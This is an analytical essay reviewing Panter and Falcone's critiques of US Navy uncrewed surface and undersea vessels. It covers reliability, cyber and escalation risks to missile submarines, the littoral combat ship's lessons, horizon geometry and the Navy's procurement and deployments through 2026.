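The ratio also leaves out the enemy. If the enemy's uncrewed scouts are breaking down just as quickly, the admiral loses nothing relative to the enemy by waiting. A fleet that puts its missiles on large uncrewed ships, as the Navy also hoped to do, would lose missiles faster too. The ratio would then fall more slowly, but the admiral might feel more pressure to fire the missiles while he still could.

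Simpler remedies include rotating vessels home and keeping good sensors on the crewed ships. Panter and Falcone recommend a version of the second, particularly for hunting submarines. Their argument applies most strongly to a fleet that has retired its older ships and has nothing to fall back on. No wargame seems to have tested this argument. Lin-Greenberg's players were deciding how to respond to the loss of one aircraft, not what to do before their remaining scouts broke down.

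In his 2023 article, Panter argues that the same fleet's small sensor craft make attractive targets for an enemy who moves first, because the opening aim of a naval war is to blind the other fleet. The enemy might even think this a fairly safe way to begin, since sinking uncrewed craft kills nobody. But an admiral who has just lost half his sensor craft may take the attack as the start of a war.

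### An intrusion that spreads

A hacker could cause the same loss of sensors faster than worn-out pumps could. Panter and Falcone mention that hackers could get in through tampered parts from a supplier or through the terminals that connect a vessel to satellites. An enemy who captures a broken-down vessel might find another way in. Once inside, the intruder may be able to move between systems and then to other vessels on the network.

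Panter's 2023 article is about how interference with unmanned vessels could affect a crisis. Interfering with one empty boat may look like a minor provocation and be intended as nothing more. But if the boat shares a network with all the vessels that search for mines and the intrusion spreads, within an afternoon the fleet could lose its ability to find mines. Its commander would have to decide whether someone was preparing to attack, and might want to act before losing anything else. Disabling a single communications satellite over the area could have a similar effect.

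How likely this is depends on how well the Navy has separated its networks, which outsiders can't judge because the work on protecting them is classified. Panter gives no example of an intrusion spreading from one naval vessel to another. He also notes that scholars still disagree about whether cyber operations encourage striking first and whether a cyberattack is likely to bring a response with bombs or missiles. The danger is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the breakdowns.

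### Missile submarines

The most serious possibility in Panter's 2023 article involves nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on submarines, which are hard to find and could retaliate even after an enemy had destroyed everything on land. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait in a crisis. If it thinks an enemy has found nearly all of them, it may feel it has to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

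Escalation can happen without either side wanting it. Scholars call it inadvertent escalation when a conventional attack, launched for ordinary military reasons, makes a country fear for its nuclear forces. The American political scientist Barry Posen published a book on the problem in 1991. It could arise with China, because outsiders don't know how far its conventional defenses overlap with the systems that protect and control its nuclear weapons.

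Panter also discusses small underwater vehicles that carry sonar and can stay at sea for a long time. Because they have no weapons or crew, the Navy may consider them harmless and deploy them widely, the same moral hazard as in the blockade. A government whose submarines they pass would worry about what they were detecting and who was receiving the information.

Panter gives the best argument on the other side in his footnote on Caverley and Dombrowski, which suggests that a crisis may be calmer if sensors and weapons are on separate vessels. A destroyer near a submarine's patrol area can both find the submarine and sink it. If an unarmed sonar vehicle does the searching instead, the other side can watch where the armed ships and aircraft are and may have some warning before an attack.

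This argument is more convincing for surface warfare than for undersea warfare. A government can usually see armed ships gathering, and a few unarmed scouts on their own are probably no cause for alarm. But a missile submarine depends on hiding, and once an unarmed vehicle has found it, an aircraft can attack it with a torpedo. The argument also assumes the other side knows what each vessel carries. That may be getting harder to tell, since several of the Navy's medium designs take interchangeable payloads, and a hull that carried only sonar last month might carry something else now.

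Finding submarines with unmanned underwater vehicles is still difficult. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, wrote that the vehicles need better propulsion, better energy storage, and more sensitive and discriminating sonar. Sending data from deep water in real time was still "a distant aspiration," so a vehicle might have to surface to report, and the submarine could move before then. Navies can also make submarines quieter or use decoys. Baker nevertheless expects engineers to solve these problems eventually, partly because submarines have trouble detecting small, slow vehicles and give away their position if they search with active sonar.

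An attacker would also need to find almost every submarine at once. If a country had six at sea and an enemy had an independent 90 percent chance of tracking each one, the chance of tracking all six would be only about 53 percent. Few governments would risk a nuclear war on those odds. But the country with the submarines doesn't know the odds, and it may be frightened long before the enemy can find nearly all of them.

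The two parts of Panter's argument are in tension, because a network of underwater sensors that could follow submarines for months would need vehicles that can run that long in salt water without repair. If uncrewed vessels are as fragile as he and Falcone argued in 2022, submarines are fairly safe for now. Making the vessels more reliable would reduce the chance that surface fleets lose their sensors, but it would also increase the danger to submarines.

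## Panter's criticism of US Navy plans and what the Navy has done since

The Navy had already tried to save money by designing the littoral combat ship (LCS) to sail with fewer sailors. The LCS was closer to having no crew than any other American warship in regular use, so in December 2021 Panter and Falcone treated it as the best available test of the idea. They concluded that it had cost more and done less than the Navy promised, and that ships with no crew would probably have the same problems.

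### What happened to the littoral combat ship

The Navy designed the LCS for a core crew of 40, while the older frigates carried 176. A small crew needs fewer bunks, less pay and fewer deliveries of food at sea, so the Navy expected each ship to be cheap to run and hoped to buy a lot of them. But it had to enlarge the core crew to about 50, and the number of people supporting the ships from shore tripled. In 2014 the Navy cut the planned class from 55 ships to 32. In 2019 Congress barred it from buying any more, and the Navy retired four of the ships early.

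Much of the maintenance had moved ashore instead of disappearing. Machinery that needs fewer operators is usually more complicated, and the Navy planned for sailors to run it and contractors to repair it in port. But the equipment kept failing at sea, and the manufacturers tightly controlled the manuals, parts and tools that sailors needed to fix it.

The crews gradually learned anyway, by experimenting at sea and watching the contractors work. Some sailors later moved to repair centers and training groups ashore, where they taught the next crews, and the Navy came to depend on contractors a little less. Panter and Falcone don't see how this could happen on a ship with nobody aboard to learn. Contractors can also fly out to a crewed ship, but an uncrewed ship has nowhere for them to sleep, so it has to return to port or meet a support ship.

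Panter's most striking example is USS Fort Worth, a littoral combat ship whose engines failed catastrophically in 2016. Investigators found that sailors had been doing a job they had not been formally assigned or briefed on, with too little supervision, while the ship's leaders dealt with another breakdown. The commander of the Pacific Fleet specifically pointed to the small crew. The Navy had already adjusted the crew three years earlier because sailors were too tired.

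Panter and Falcone also describe a sailor as the last backup. If the automatic fire suppression fails, a sailor can use an extinguisher, and if a gun's electronic controls fail, a sailor can aim it by hand. Sailors can also repair the other backups, which matters against an enemy who keeps attacking. An uncrewed ship with one main pump and two spares has no working pumps after three attacks that each disable one, but a crew that repairs one pump between attacks can keep a pump running until the parts run out. Panter and Falcone admit that many shipboard systems are too complicated for any sailor to repair, so the argument mostly concerns simple but critical things such as a leaking fire main.

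They made three recommendations:

1. Develop the ships in short stages, with tests on land and advice from the people who will use them, so that a design flaw doesn't get into many hulls.
2. Use uncrewed vessels only for missions where surviving the first few salvos matters little to the rest of the fight.
3. Stop calling the vessels expendable if the fleet depends on having a lot of them. Some will need repair or a tow during combat, and the Navy will have to pay for crewed ships to do that.

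### Where the comparison breaks down

The Fort Worth is a weaker example than it looks. Panter and Falcone acknowledge that the main cause was operator error, which couldn't happen in quite the same way on a ship with no operators aboard. They also say the Navy blamed most other LCS engineering failures on bad design or installation, which can ruin a ship with any size of crew. The LCS was built for speeds above 40 knots and had to integrate new software, networks and engines at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of its trouble came from having few sailors. Panter and Falcone respond, borrowing an argument from Senator John McCain, that such faults do less harm when someone aboard can fix them.

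A crew of 40 may also be worse than a crew of 176 or no crew at all. The LCS needed bunks, a galley, fresh water and air conditioning, but had too few people to maintain the ship properly. A vessel designed to sail without a crew can leave all that out, so fewer things can break. DARPA built Defiant on this principle.

The comparison is more convincing on the cost of support, though nobody can test it yet because the Navy has never maintained a large force of uncrewed ships. The Navy may come to depend on contractors even more than it did with the LCS. In April 2026, Rebecca Gassler, then in charge of buying the Navy's robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, then director of surface warfare, told a Senate subcommittee that the Navy was exploring deals in which contractors would operate the vessels and either the contractors or the government would own them (Gassler and Trinque 2026,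 *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*). A company paid only when a vessel works has a good reason to keep it reliable, but the Navy would learn even less about repairing it than LCS crews did.

### The missing explanation of what the fleet was for

In 2022 the Navy was reportedly aiming for 81 to 153 uncrewed surface vessels and 18 to 50 undersea ones by 2045. Even the lower figures would have been a big change for a navy with fewer than 300 crewed ships. Critics complained that the Navy had not explained what the new vessels would do.

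The complaint began with the *Unmanned Campaign Framework* of March 2021. Two days after the Navy released it, Representative Elaine Luria, a former naval officer, called it "full of buzzwords and platitude but really short on details." Officials promised her a classified concept of operations, a detailed account of how a force will be used. She replied that her biggest question was "it is a fleet to do what?" Representative Rob Wittman warned that he would not support a "misguided acquisition program" (USNI News, 2021). Navy leaders answered that they would reduce the risk by testing machinery on land and running prototypes for many hours before buying.

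In October 2023, The National Interest published an article on Luria's question that examined what uncrewed vessels would add to each of the Navy's main missions. It appeared on the same day as Panter's article on sensors and makes several of the same points.

Panter allowed that uncrewed vessels might help forward presence by freeing crewed ships for port visits, leaving aside whether anyone takes an expendable ship seriously as a signal. But the Navy had promised human control of any vessel with missiles, and that control would probably come from crewed ships nearby, which could end up busier than before.

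Power projection means attacking targets on land or supporting troops there. Destroyers and submarines can already fire missiles for this. The concern in The National Interest was therefore more about what would happen if large uncrewed vessels failed after the Navy had cut its crewed fleet to pay for them than about what those vessels would add.

The case for uncrewed vessels seemed strongest in sea control, which means fighting enemy ships, submarines and aircraft so that friendly ships can use an area. But an armed vessel far from its controllers needs something to relay their orders. If the enemy has disabled the satellites, other vessels and aircraft must relay them. If those are cheap craft that the Navy expects to lose, crewed ships may eventually have to move closer to the enemy to replace them.

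Panter is more positive about using unmanned vessels for maritime security, which includes catching smugglers, pirates and other criminals. He adds in his October 2023 article that cheap sensors could help identify the paramilitary and civilian vessels that China uses to enforce its claims at sea. Many of these vessels try to hide what they are doing, but a camera that stays in the area for weeks has a good chance of recording it.

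### How far a small vessel can see

Panter's main reservation about uncrewed lookouts is geometric. The horizon is about √(2*Rh*) away from a camera at height *h*, where *R* is the Earth's radius. With *h* in metres, that is about 3.57 × √*h* kilometres. The area in view is a circle with that radius.

| Camera | Height | Distance to horizon | Sea in view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small uncrewed craft | 4 m | 7 km | 160 km² |
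| Top of a tall ship | 36 m | 21 km | 1,440 km² |
| Patrol aircraft | 2,500 m | 179 km | 100,000 km² |

The tall ship's camera is nine times as high as the small craft's, so it sees three times as far and covers nine times the area. The South China Sea covers roughly 3.5 million square kilometres. About 22,000 small craft with cameras four metres up would be needed to watch all of it at once, even if their fields of view fitted together without gaps or overlaps.

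Warships are easier to spot because their tall masts show above the horizon. In clear weather, the small craft could see the top of a 36-metre mast from about 29 kilometres, which reduces the number of craft needed to about 1,400. That is still a lot of boats for a job that satellites and aircraft already do. But four small craft in a line could watch a strait 50 kilometres wide, which is much closer to the use Panter recommends.

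The growing number of satellites in low orbit also makes cameras on small craft at sea less necessary, according to The National Interest. Panter thinks extra sensors would be useful if an enemy disabled those satellites. But a craft beyond the horizon often needs a satellite to send its pictures home, so an attack on satellites may also keep it from reporting. The formula doesn't apply to sonar, and Panter also sees a use for undersea vehicles that measure depth, salt and temperature to help the Navy hunt submarines.

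### What the Navy ordered

The Navy has since changed the plans that Panter criticized. In 2025 it merged its large and medium unmanned surface vessel programs into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The basic version would carry at least two forty-foot shipping containers, which could hold missiles, sensors or other equipment. In its budget documents, the Navy put surveillance and targeting first, which is close to the use Panter finds least controversial. But its July 2025 request to industry also mentioned attacks on ships and on land.

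The program lasted about a year. In March 2026 the Navy replaced it with what it calls a marketplace, in which companies offer designs that are nearly ready and the Navy tests them at sea. Seven companies took part in the trials. On September 29 the Navy ordered ten vessels each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic, at an average of $40 million per vessel (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). The first should arrive by the end of September 2027.

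The Navy's order of thirty vessels, split among three competing designs, partly follows Panter and Falcone's first recommendation. Three designs are less likely to share a flaw than thirty copies of one, though the Navy will need separate parts and training for each. But it placed the order after short trials, and if one design has a fault that takes months to appear, the Navy may have most of the ten vessels of that design before anyone finds it.

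Funding for the Navy's uncrewed surface vessels has grown quickly. The Navy budgeted only $203 million for them for fiscal 2026, according to The Cipher Brief. President Trump's 2025 budget law then provided roughly $2.1 billion for the medium vessels alone (Navy Times, 2026). The five-year plan includes another $3.11 billion for fiscal 2027 to 2031, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy’s MUSV programme could lay the USV procurement blueprint*, and ExecutiveBiz reports a planned fleet of 47 by the end of that period.

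That $3.11 billion for 47 vessels works out to about $66 million each, well above the contract price. The difference may be for payloads or support, or the planners may have expected higher bids, since they published the plan four months before the contracts. Even $66 million is far less than the roughly half a billion dollars an LCS cost, so the Navy has made some progress toward a low purchase price. But the LCS also looked affordable at this stage, and Panter and Falcone's claims about running costs remain untested.

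If the Navy has 47 medium vessels by 2031, it will be on course for the low end of its 2022 range. The number of small craft has grown much faster, from four at the start of 2025 to nearly 400 by the end of the year, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*. A rear admiral told the same conference that he expected about 45 percent of the surface force to be uncrewed by 2045.

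The undersea plans have gone less well. In April 2023 the Navy planned to buy one Orca, an Extra-Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle, in each of fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028, at $113 million to $118 million each, according to *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (O'Rourke, 2023). Two years later, government auditors reported that delays might keep the Orca from ever becoming a regular program, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs*. These delays are consistent with Panter's warning that introducing uncrewed vessels might take longer than expected.

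### What Congress demanded

In December 2025, Congress passed a law that addresses concerns like the engineers'. The Navy can't accept a medium or large uncrewed surface vessel until its propulsion and electrical systems, or a representative copy of them, have run for 720 hours (thirty days) without maintenance or repair. That is much longer than most of the trials so far. But the law lets companies run the test on land, where the systems aren't exposed to waves that shake circuit cards or sea life that clogs intakes.

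Another clause of the same law required the Modular Attack Surface Craft to be designed without living quarters or other support for people. A few months earlier, the Navy had told companies it would like room for eight people for up to two weeks. Removing that room would reduce the risk of the accident Panter describes, in which an attacker strikes a crewed ship, thinking it is empty. But the Navy has since cancelled the program named in the clause, so the clause may not apply to the vessels now on order.

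Congress approves the funding for these ships, and the Congressional Research Service also lists the risk of miscalculation or escalation at sea among the questions that members might ask about them, citing Panter's 2023 article.

### The case for going faster

Gassler and Trinque compare the uncrewed vessels to the Scouting Force, the cruisers and destroyers that searched ahead of the American battle fleet before and during the Second World War. The new vessels would scout, screen the main force, and harass and wear down the enemy. They could take risks that the Navy wouldn't accept for a crewed ship, which would free the expensive destroyers for harder work.

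A rough calculation shows why this appeals to the Navy. Trade reporters expect the armed vessels to carry a container with four missile tubes. With two such containers each, twelve vessels would have 96 tubes, as many as a modern destroyer. At the September price, the twelve would cost about $480 million without launchers or missiles, while a new destroyer costs more than $2 billion. The enemy would also have to find and hit twelve ships instead of one. But the destroyer can find its own targets and shoot down incoming missiles, while the twelve vessels would need other ships to do much of that for them.

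Gassler and Trinque said that controlling the sea would take both crewed and uncrewed ships, and that crewed ships would keep command of the uncrewed ones in the hardest fighting. Some advocates want to go further. In September 2026, a leader of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, said the Navy had to "start killing manned programs" (Seck, 2026, *Navy must ‘start killing manned programs,’ defense official says*). If the Navy cut crewed programs before the uncrewed ships were proven, it would run the risk that The National Interest described.

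### What the vessels have done at sea

In autumn 2025 the Navy used drones to sink a retired frigate, the former USS Simpson, in the Atlantic. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026), which summarizes a Defense One report, says that a single littoral combat ship (LCS), USS Cooperstown, launched the aerial and surface drones, while command centers ashore coordinated the attack. The Simpson belonged to a class of frigates that the LCS was supposed to replace. The exercise showed that a ship with a small crew can be a useful base for drones, a role that neither the LCS's designers nor its critics had emphasized. But the Simpson had no crew to shoot back or put out fires, so the exercise is weak evidence of how well drones would work against a defended warship. It also showed that ships launching drones had nobody assigned to coordinate them, so automation had again created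 a new job for a person.

The war with Iran is better evidence that small vessels are useful. In the summer of 2026 a Corsair, a small Saronic boat, picked up two helicopter crewmen who had come down in the Strait of Hormuz, and underwater vehicles helped clear mines there, according to Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*. In 2023 The National Interest could fairly say that American uncrewed surface vessels did little except identify other ships in safe waters, but that is no longer true.

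Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao said the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt's strike group deployed on October 8, 2026, with a medium uncrewed vessel, the first carrier group to do so. The Navy would not tell Vincent which vessel it was, but Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* had earlier identified it as Seahawk, a sister of Sea Hunter. Cao said, "Imagine having more guns out there," but the analysts interviewed in the Breaking Defense article expected the vessel to work mainly as a scout. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organization, said it could do many of a helicopter's surveillance jobs for much longer.

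Clark also pointed out that Seahawk is slower than the carrier and may need fuel more often than the other ships, which would mean more visits from vulnerable tankers. A few weeks before the deployment, the destroyer USS Chafee practiced refueling Seahawk at sea (Barrett, 2026, *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling*). Panter and Falcone predicted that uncrewed vessels would take up crewed ships' time, and so far they are right, though one vessel is a small burden for a carrier group and forty-seven would be a larger one.

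Panter's complaint that the Navy hadn't explained how it would use these vessels has also held up fairly well. In January 2026 officials were still finishing their concepts of operations for small and medium vessels. In February Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, said he wasn't ready to release a strategy for these vessels. A House draft of the next defense law would bar the Navy from accepting a vessel until it had confirmed that such a concept existed. In late October, Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*, still wrote of "key questions" about how the Navy planned to use its uncrewed boats.

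Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research organization, told Breaking Defense that the Navy was right to work out its ideas while using the vessels. She has a point, since no document written in 2021 could have told the Navy how often Seahawk needs fuel. But the Navy ordered thirty more vessels nine days before the Roosevelt deployment began, so lessons from Seahawk will come too late to affect that choice of designs. And unless someone attacks Seahawk, the voyage won't show whether such a ship can survive the first salvo, which Panter and Falcone thought mattered most.
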